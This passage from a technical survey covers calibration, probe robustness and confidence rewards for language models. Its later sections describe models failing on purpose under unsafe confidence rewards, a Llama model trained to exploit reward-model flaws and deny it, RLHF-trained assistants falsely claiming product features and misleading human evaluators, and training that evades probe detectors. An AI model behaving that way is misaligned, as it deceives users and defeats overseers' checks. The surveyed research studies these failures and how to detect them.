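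Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise, because the 100 hard calibration cases must represent 40% of the new data. The 1,000 weighted cases give about as much precision as 500 unweighted ones, by the standard formula $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, where $w$ is each case's weight. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) derives a bound whose error term grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, so a large shift may require a much larger calibration set.

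A change in the error rate on one type of case is a more serious problem. If the error rate on hard cases rises from 20% to 35%, the overall rate becomes 15.2%, but the weighted estimate is still 9.2%. This change cannot be detected from the new inputs alone, which is consistent with Garg and colleagues' impossibility theorem. The estimate can also fail if some new inputs never occurred in the calibration data, the weights are wrong, or there are too few cases.

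Developers often have to use approximate weights. *CORA* (2026) describes a safeguard for agents that operate mobile phones. The safeguard weights past cases by how common each app has become and caps the weights, but the paper does not claim that this restores the exact guarantee.

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) extends reweighting to limits on the error rate among the cases a system answers. But a system can meet such a limit by answering almost nothing, so Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, studied systems that must also answer a minimum share of the new cases. Their method either certifies a threshold that meets both requirements or certifies none.

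The tests covered 1,024 synthetic settings. The method certified a threshold in 583 of them when given the exact weights, but in only 8 when it had to estimate the weights. Neither version broke a requirement in the settings it certified. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact clearly broke at least one requirement in 662 settings.

Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues proved that if a developer knows only an upper limit on the weights, no valid method can reliably certify every system that meets the requirements by a margin, however much data it has. Their practical version assumes that the inputs fall into known groups and that only the groups' shares change. When they moved a question-answering system from SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles) to NewsQA (questions about news stories), the method did not certify it. A later check suggested that no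 threshold would have met both requirements.

### Probes on unfamiliar tasks

Reweighting corrects an estimated error rate, but it does not help if the score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. This can happen to probes when users ask a language model about a new subject or give it a different kind of task.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on ten datasets covering trivia, maths, film reviews and other tasks. The probes worked best on the tokens of the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one version of Mistral 7B, AUROC on trivia was 0.85 at the exact answer and 0.71 at the last token of the response. But the probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks, they did no better than scores that need no training and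 are computed from the model's output logits. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several "skill-specific" kinds of truthfulness information instead of a universal one. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes likewise transferred from trivia to other facts but not to school maths.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) measured how probes' performance falls as the training data become less like the test data in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They used their framework, ProbeDrift, which covers question answering and summarisation, to train more than 2,000 probes on 1,800 examples each. There were five training settings, listed here from most to least similar to the test data. The examples came from the same dataset as the test, from nine other datasets covering both tasks, from one other dataset for the same task, from several datasets for the other task, or from one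 dataset for the other task.

The main measure of correctness was AlignScore, an automatic grade for how well an answer agrees with a reference answer. Since this grade can take any value between 0 and 1, they used a measure that does not need a strict division into right and wrong. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) starts from a curve. One removes answers in order, beginning with the least confident, and tracks the average grade of those that remain. Then

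$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area for the score} - \text{area for random order}}{\text{area for perfect order} - \text{area for random order}}$$

A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing, and a negative value is worse than guessing. The earlier example had five attempts, with successes at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and failures at 0.7 and 0.3. The success rate among the remaining attempts, averaged over the five possible cut-offs, is 0.80. A perfect order would give 0.87 and a random one 0.60, so the PRR is about 0.75.

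These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training data | Middle-layer probe, short answers | Last-layer probe, short answers | Sequence probability, short answers | Middle-layer probe, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Nine others, both tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| One other, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Several, other task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
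| One, other task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.04 |

*PRR, averaged over three test sets for each answer length, from Stacey and colleagues.*

Sequence probability needs no training, so its result is the same in every row. On short answers, the middle-layer probe beat it only when the probe was trained on data from the test dataset. For Gemma 2 9B, the probe did not beat it even then (0.58 against 0.64). Of the eleven trained methods in the main comparison, only one beat sequence probability on short answers after any of the shifts. That method combined a trained score with sequence probability, and it was better only for Llama in the nearest shift (0.59 against 0.57).

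Performance did not decline steadily across the five settings, since training on one dataset from the same task gave worse results than training on several from the other task. For the short-answer tests, that one dataset consisted of medical questions, so the subject changed along with the dataset, and the probe was trained on less varied data. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that several things change at once between their settings, including answer length and difficulty.

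On long answers, which averaged 37 words compared with 2 for short answers, probes trained on AlignScore fell close to chance after every shift. Sequence probability was also near chance, with a PRR of −0.01. The grading method may explain part of the probes' drop. When GPT-5 graded the answers for both training and testing on a set of medical research questions, the middle-layer probe had a PRR of 0.69 on familiar data and 0.31 to 0.46 after two shifts. When AlignScore graded the test answers, the same probes scored between −0.11 and 0.13. In a check on 50 pairs of summaries, AlignScore agreed only weakly with a human's preferences.

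### Why the probes fail and what helps

Stacey and colleagues argue that the information about correctness remains in the hidden states but changes location. Linear probes still work well when trained and tested on the same dataset. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and right answers had a high first number on trivia but a high second number on summaries. A probe trained on trivia would read only the first number, so it would be useless on summaries, but a new probe could learn to read the second.

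In the real data, a simple linear predictor did worse when it had learned only from other datasets. On TriviaQA, the rank correlation between its predictions and AlignScore was 0.54 when it had learned from the same dataset and 0.26 when it had learned from nine others. On the medical research questions, the correlation fell from 0.35 to −0.07. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) also reports that the directions for different types of task are nearly perpendicular.

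Some design choices hardly matter on familiar data but make probes more robust when the inputs change, so a developer who tests only on familiar data could easily miss their benefit. Averaged over two models and three datasets, a middle-layer probe had a PRR of 0.58 on familiar data, compared with 0.52 for a last-layer probe. After training on several datasets from the other task, the middle-layer probe had a PRR of 0.25 and the last-layer probe −0.05. Averaging the hidden states over all the answer's tokens, instead of reading only the last token, raised PRR from 0.57 to 0.58 on familiar data and from 0.09 to 0.25 after the change of task.

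More complex probes did little to improve robustness, and quadrupling the training data helped only slightly. Linear probes could be less robust than small neural networks, depending on how the researchers fitted them.

Stacey and colleagues also tried a method that relies less on the probe as inputs become less familiar. It ranks answers once by the probe's score and once by sequence probability, then takes a weighted average of the two ranks. Sequence probability gets at least half the weight, and all of it when an input is farther from the training data than half of the training examples are. For Llama's short answers, the PRR was 0.66 on familiar data, 0.61 in the nearest shift and 0.57 in the other three, the same as sequence probability alone. For long answers, the method did worse than the probe on familiar data (0.20 against 0.32) because sequence probability was uninformative there.

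### Studies that report good transfer

Several studies report that probes transfer well, but tests with good results tended to involve smaller shifts or synthetic data. Stacey and colleagues surveyed earlier work and found that 54% of papers tested only one type of shift and 46% left out a strong baseline that needs no training. No two papers used the same combination of unfamiliar datasets.

In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), probes transferred well between GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. A probe trained on the school problems did almost as well on the competition problems as one trained on the competition problems themselves. Transfer in the other direction was slightly weaker. The competition problems are much harder, but both sets require mathematical reasoning, so the probes may be detecting a signal specific to that skill.

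Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tested whether better training labels improve transfer. An ordinary probe may learn a shortcut, for example that long answers in its training set are usually wrong. To prevent this, they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was accurate. Each word followed equal numbers of right and wrong answers in the training data, so neither the answer's length nor the added word could predict the label on its own.

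Bhandari and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on two other sets of factual questions, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects. The new probes beat ordinary ones in five of six comparisons, but the ordinary ones did better on TriviaQA itself for two of the three models. The two types of probe also take their input from different tokens, so the difference in their training labels may not explain the whole improvement. The study mainly compared the new probes with other probes, so it is unclear whether sequence probability would have done as well.

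Even among factual questions, how well a probe transfers to new datasets depends on the model. Kazei trained probes on one dataset, tested them on others, and compared their accuracy with a baseline of always predicting the more common outcome. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probes beat this baseline by 18.9 percentage points on the training dataset and 15.2 points on the others. For the Gemma and Qwen models, the transferred probes were on average less accurate than the baseline.

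*How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more varied training data help probes transfer. The probes read the hidden state of Gemma 3 4B just before it answered questions from nine medical datasets and five reading-comprehension datasets.

| Training data | AUROC, medical | AUROC, reading |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.624 | 0.759 |
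| One other dataset of the same kind | 0.558 | 0.709 |
| All other datasets of the same kind | 0.627 | 0.763 |
| The same, using 250 selected numbers per hidden state | 0.689 | 0.807 |
| The same, using 250 random numbers per hidden state | 0.678 | 0.788 |

Training on combined datasets made up for the loss from transfer, but it also gave the medical probes about eight times as many training questions, so the variety of the data may not be the only reason. Using only 250 of the 2,560 numbers in each hidden state raised AUROC further. Most of this gain came from making the probe smaller, since 250 numbers picked at random did nearly as well as the best selection.

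None of this made the probes work across both kinds of task. Jafar and colleagues trained probes on either medical questions or reading comprehension and tested them on the other. The average AUROC was 0.500 in one direction and 0.489 in the other. They also adjusted the training data to match the spread of the new hidden states, which requires no new labels. This raised AUROC from 0.657 to 0.691 for one version of the medical probe but made the reading probes worse.

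A few labelled examples from the new task may be more useful. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, estimates of the direction that separates right from wrong answers stopped improving after about 50 labelled examples. If the hidden states still contain this information, a developer can therefore train a new probe for each task with few examples, provided that someone can grade the answers.

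## What training does to a model's confidence

Further training changes a model, so a failure predictor can lose accuracy even when the inputs stay the same. Language models that reason step by step get much of their skill from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In the standard version, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and each solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the solutions with above-average rewards more likely.

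### Why guessing pays

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise does not depend on the confidence the model states, so nothing in the training makes a stated confidence of 90% match a 90% success rate. It also encourages guessing, because a model with a 5% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.05 by answering and 0 by writing "I don't know".

Token probabilities and agreement between samples can lose their calibration too. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and these shares match each answer's chance of being right. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, the model's average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, but always giving A would raise it to 0.60. Training therefore pushes the model towards A, until all its samples agree on an answer that is right only 60% of the time.

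Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks create the same incentive, because developers choose data, training methods and models partly by their benchmark scores. Of ten influential benchmarks that they examined, nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
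|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

Judged by accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers.

Their remedy is to penalise errors according to a confidence target $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. With a target of 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so a model with a chance $p$ of being right expects to score

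$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3,$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is above 0.75. Answering earns 0.2 on average at a chance of 80% and loses 0.2 at 70%. (The 2025 version of the paper, by Kalai and colleagues, misprints this penalty as 2, which would make answering worthwhile from a chance of 2/3.)

This grading scheme applies Chow's rule for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues also state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. When both OpenAI models received a prompt stating that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini, so its lower accuracy in the table came from abstaining rather than from having less knowledge.

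They also tested whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. They tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When no penalty was mentioned, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models, with GPT-5 falling from 49% to 42%. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised all four scores, with GPT-5 rising from 0.18 to 0.30.

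However, stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. They abstained more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers.

### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

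In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reprint the plots.

Newer results for small open models are more mixed. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared models' stated confidence before and after training that rewarded only correct answers. The table shows the changes in accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE).

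| Model and training data | Accuracy, similar tasks | ECE, similar tasks | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions about several texts | 40% → 63% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 53% → 54% | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 56% → 73% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 48% → 53% | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 56% → 67% | 0.42 → 0.32 | 51% → 47% | 0.34 → 0.48 |

*The first two rows are from Damani and colleagues and the third from Lee and Lee.*

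On tasks like those in training, calibration improved because the model had been overconfident and its accuracy rose closer to its confidence. On other tasks, accuracy rose less or fell, and calibration got worse. A developer who checks calibration only on the training task would therefore miss this decline. In both of Damani and colleagues' experiments, the trained model's stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52.

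Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured the probability that Qwen3-8B assigned to its own solutions. On a set of competition problems, training that rewarded only correctness raised the average from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five maths tests, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.311 to 0.248 as accuracy rose. But a similar measure, limited to the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so the remaining overconfidence became more severe.

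### Adding confidence to the reward

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), makes the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtracts the squared error of that confidence from the reward:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

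$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.7 earns an average reward of 0.49, while stating 1 earns 0.40. As with the Brier score, the model does best by stating the true chance $p$, which earns $p^2$ on average. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each came with eight paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so that the model would face varying degrees of uncertainty. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally its confidence. They compared it with a model trained only for correctness, which they tested both alone and with a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier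 that predicted that model's errors.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Much of the improvement on the training task came from lowering the average confidence to the right level. RLCR's Brier score on that task was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for correctness-only training, but stating 62% for every answer would have scored about 0.24. On other tasks, RLCR more than halved the calibration error, to 0.21, which is still large. When the model gave contradictory answers to the same question, its confidences in them sometimes added up to more than 100%.

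RLCR had less of an advantage in maths. Its calibration error matched the classifier's, at 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.67, compared with the classifier's 0.78. Before the reinforcement learning, a short round of training on written analyses of uncertainty raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78. But the resulting model's accuracy on other tasks was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR.

Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward, not from the written analysis. When the RLCR model skipped its analysis, its calibration error on the training task rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained only for correctness lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

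### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

In Damani and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the training tasks was less than a percentage point lower with RLCR than with correctness-only training. Other teams found larger drops. Ma and colleagues report that a model trained with RLCR solved 32.8% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 40.0% after correctness-only training. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems per attempt. On a larger set of programming tasks, the success rate was 26.7% with RLCR and 32.0% without it. Lee and Lee trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths, and its accuracy was 52.1% with RLCR and 59.5% with the correctness-only reward.

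The formula describes the best possible result of training, not how easily training reaches it, so these losses do not contradict it. Ma and colleagues argue that the goals of correctness and calibration conflict during training. If an overconfident model is right more often when it is more confident, making correct solutions more likely raises its confidence further, while the calibration reward pushes its confidence down. RLCR also gives a weaker incentive to improve on hard problems. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to a correctness-only reward but only 0.03 to $p^2$.

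Ma and colleagues address this by training the two parts of the output separately. The correctness reward changes only how the model writes its solution, and the confidence reward changes only the number that follows. Over five maths tests, this gave an accuracy of 60.8% and a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 57.3% and 0.258 without the separation.

Ma and colleagues base their confidence reward on the absolute error instead of the squared error. On its own, this would reward the model for exaggerating its confidence. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average absolute error is 0.30 if the model states 1 and 0.42 if it states 0.7. To counter this incentive, they compare the stated confidence with a mixture of two values: whether this answer was right, and the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same problem.

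### Failing on purpose

When one reward covers both the answer and the confidence, a model can make its failures perfectly predictable by failing on purpose. Whether this increases its reward depends on how inaccurate confidence is penalised. A common alternative to squared error is the logarithmic penalty, which adds $\ln q$ to the reward for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the model's stated confidence that it is right. This penalty also favours honest confidence, but it can grow without limit.

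Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem. If it tries and honestly states 0.1, its expected reward with the logarithmic penalty is

$$0.1 + 0.1\ln 0.1 + 0.9\ln 0.9 \approx -0.23.$$

A model that deliberately writes a wrong answer and states a confidence of 0 earns exactly 0. With the squared penalty, an honest attempt with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1² = 0.01 on average, so trying is better. If the penalty is doubled, the expected reward for an honest attempt becomes $p - 2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of being right, and this is negative when $p$ is between 0 and 50%.

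| Penalty | Honest attempt, 10% chance | Deliberate error | Deliberate error pays when the chance is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.01 | 0 | never |
| Squared error, doubled | −0.08 | 0 | below 50% |
| Logarithmic | −0.23 | 0 | below about 65% |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe from this kind of exploitation. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Honesty must pay, and higher confidence must never lower $f$ or raise $g$. The remaining condition is

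$$f(0) \ge g(0),$$

meaning that at zero confidence, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. The reason is that an honest model's expected reward changes with its chance of success $p$ at the rate $f(p) - g(p)$. This gap is smallest at zero, so if it is not negative there, a better chance of success never lowers the expected reward. RLCR passes, because both rewards are 0 at zero confidence. With the doubled penalty, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0.

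Tan and colleagues also connected these rewards to Kalai and colleagues' grading scheme. Imagine drawing the target $t$ at random, treating the model as having answered only if its stated confidence is above $t$, and charging $t/(1-t)$ for an error. The average score over all targets is a safe reward. If low targets are more likely than high ones, with a probability density of $2(1-t)$, the average scores are

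$$f(c) = \int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2,$$

which is exactly the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains a model for many error penalties at once.

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with different rewards on several datasets to see whether models would exploit unsafe rewards in practice. The table shows the model's accuracy on the easier problems in DeepMath, a maths dataset, and on questions with some of their accompanying texts removed.

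| Reward | DeepMath, easy | Questions, easy | Questions, medium | Questions, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53% | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Squared error only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 0% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Correctness and doubled squared error | 0% | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness and squared error (RLCR) | 51% | 63% | 42% | 20% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as we would expect if it gave up mainly on questions it was likely to get wrong. Some models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which Tan and colleagues count as wrong, so part of the drop may come from models reasonably declining to answer questions with missing evidence. But that can't explain the collapse on DeepMath, where the same model could solve about half of the easy problems.

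Unsafe rewards did not always cause harm. On another maths dataset, the doubled penalty hardly changed accuracy, even on hard problems that the model solved about 32% of the time. A logarithmic penalty reduced to about a fifth of its normal size also did no visible damage. This smaller penalty is provably safe if the stated confidence cannot fall below 1/203, which keeps the penalty from growing without limit.

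A safe reward can still reduce accuracy. A safe reward that weights all targets equally penalizes overconfidence on wrong answers more heavily than RLCR does when confidence is close to 1. With this reward, accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems was only 33%. Across most of the models and datasets, rewards that penalized overconfidence more relative to underconfidence made models less overconfident. A developer can therefore choose a reward based on which error is worse.

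### Confidence in the reasoning

RL-ARC, which Lee and Lee published in October 2026, tries to improve RLCR on unfamiliar tasks. The model states two numbers: its confidence in the answer, $c_a$, and its confidence in the reasoning that led there, $c_r$. The reward is RLCR's, minus an extra penalty:

$$\begin{cases}\lambda_1 (c_a - c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \lambda_2\, c_r^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

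where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of each part. The idea is that a model should be sure of an answer only if it is also sure of the reasoning. These are the results for Qwen3-8B after training on maths:

| Method | Accuracy, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.66 | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
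| RLCR | 66.0% | 0.76 | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.83 | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |

RL-ARC recovered more than half of the maths accuracy that the Llama model had lost through RLCR, bringing accuracy to 56.7%. For Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC reduced the calibration error on other tasks from 0.20 to 0.16, but AUROC stayed at 0.54.

The extra penalty also gives a model a reason to understate its confidence. A low $c_r$ reduces what the model loses if its answer is wrong, and $c_a$ has to stay close to $c_r$ in case the answer is right. If both strengths are 1 and the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating an answer confidence of about 0.58. With strengths of 0.1, the best value is 0.69. A deliberate error still gets a reward of at most 0, so the reward does not encourage failing on purpose.

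A downward bias would improve calibration on unfamiliar tasks, where models tend to be overconfident. But this incentive cannot fully explain RL-ARC's results. When Lee and Lee kept only the penalty for wrong answers, Qwen2.5-7B had its lowest calibration error on other tasks, 0.15. With that penalty alone, the model has no incentive to lower its answer confidence, since it can avoid the penalty by setting $c_r$ to 0. Training the model to doubt its reasoning may have made it doubt its answers as well.

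## Whether training can teach a model to hide its failures

A coding agent may report that a broken program works for several reasons, which look the same to the user but need different remedies. The agent may have no information that anything went wrong, in which case it needs a better way to check its work. It may hold a usable signal of the failure, for example in its hidden states, that never reaches its report. A probe or a different question may then bring the signal out. Or training may have rewarded the agent for looking successful, so that it reports success whatever its hidden states contain. In that case, the developer has to change the reward.

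### Looking for an unreported signal

Researchers can train probes on a model's hidden states to look for information that is missing from its answers. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 corrections from Gemma 3 12B for each false claim they tested, then selected the best one using either probes or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. Corrections selected with probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. The hidden states therefore seem to contain information that is missing from the ratings, though the probes also had the advantage of being trained on graded examples.

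In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in a reward model and to deny doing so. When asked, the model never admitted exploiting them. Dietz and colleagues added a small set of weights and trained them to review the model's answers honestly. They switched these weights on only after the model had answered. The model then flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a flaw and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the others. An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B reading the same answers flagged only 46.1% of those that exploited a flaw.

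The training examples for the added weights did not contain the invented flaws, so the information about them must already have been in the model. But the ordinary Llama was not given a list of the flaws, and it might have caught more with one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model had information that its answers denied, and weaker evidence that its hidden states held a private record of each answer.

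Showing that a signal is missing is harder, because a probe can fail for other reasons. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma 2 9B on a game in which the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1. The model earned rewards for telling an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. A probe trained on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 for reading the true value in conversations with rivals. The probe ranked these conversations almost perfectly in reverse, so the information was still there. With allies, the true value and the rewarded answer are always the same, so the probe's training data could not determine which of the two it would follow.

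A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached an AUROC of 1.000. It had about twice as many training examples, and it may have read a copy of the value stated in the prompt. Still, a probe trained only on cases where a model reports truthfully cannot establish that the model no longer represents the truth in other cases.

### Comparing a model before and after training

To blame training for false reports, one has to compare the model before and after it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, did this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward reflects what people approve of. Their models acted as shopping assistants and received rewards for satisfying the user. The researchers controlled whether the assistant's information showed that a product had the feature the user wanted, showed that it lacked the feature, or left the question open.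 These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | Claimed the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The assistant might have made more false claims because training had confused it about the products. To check, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and used the probabilities it gave each answer to estimate its beliefs. After training, the correlation between these beliefs and the assistant's claims was weaker by 0.285. They conclude that training had mainly made the assistant less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. This measure of belief is imperfect because training can also change how a model answers multiple-choice questions.

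Rewarding approval can also make failures harder for people to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge programs and answers about long texts within a few minutes. Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed the share that was correct. On programming problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 29.6% of its programs before training and 47.9% after. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model's errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

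Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that had detected deliberately planted bad code with an AUROC of 0.993. It did little better than chance on the errors of the model they had trained. The model may still have had a signal of its errors that the probe missed. The probe was built from two example answers to the question "Are you a helpful AI?", so it may have measured something other than errors.

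### When a failure signal enters the reward

A developer can try to reduce failures by including a failure signal in the reward. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) describes a system that rewards answers for matching a reference answer and penalises them according to the hallucination risk that a frozen critic estimates from the model's attention. A model can lower such a penalty by making fewer errors or by changing the signal.

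The reward alone cannot show which of these happened. Suppose a model fails on 30% of tasks, and a probe gives its failures an average risk score of 0.8 and its successes 0.1. The average penalty is

$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.31.$$

The penalty falls to 0.205 if the model halves its failure rate and the probe works as before. It also falls to 0.205 if the model fails as often as before but the probe's average score on failures drops to 0.45. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to measure the failure rate independently and check whether the probe still separates failures from successes.

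Rewards for stated confidence have a similar weakness, since some of them encourage a model to fail on purpose. More generally, models can learn to behave badly without triggering a detector that developers use to train them.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested for both outcomes on Gemma 3 1B, a small model without safety training. A reply to a toxic online comment counted as a failure if a separate text classifier rated the reply toxic. They trained probes on the model's hidden states to detect such replies, then used the probes in two kinds of training.

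In preference training, the original model wrote five replies to each comment. The probe picked the least and most toxic of them, and the model learned to prefer the first to the second. In imitation training, the model learned to predict the text of toxic comments, with the probe's toxicity score $p(h)$ added to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, p(h)$$

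Here $h$ is the model's current hidden state, averaged over the text, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Wehner and Fritz then measured the AUROC of the probes used in training, of probes they had held out, and of new probes fitted to the trained model.

| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences chosen by a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
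| Preferences chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Imitation, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before preference training, 23% of replies were toxic. The training reduced that share, and the probes still worked well afterwards. Imitation training raised the share from 22%, and the penalty prevented only a little of the increase. It also made the probe used in training slightly less accurate, but a new probe recovered the lost accuracy, so the hidden states still contained the information about toxicity, in a slightly different direction.

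Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training favors keeping the features that the probe reads. A simpler explanation is that the probe scored only the original model's replies, before training began. The model then learned from text alone, so changing its hidden states could not directly lower the loss, as it could with the imitation penalty.

Neither explanation accounts for why the new probes were weak after training with the text classifier, and that result may be noise. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and measured toxicity on 100 comments, so the penalty's apparent benefit amounts to three replies. They could not determine whether preference training had removed the tendency to write toxic replies or only kept it out of the output. Toxicity is also easy to see in the text, unlike many wrong answers.

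### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

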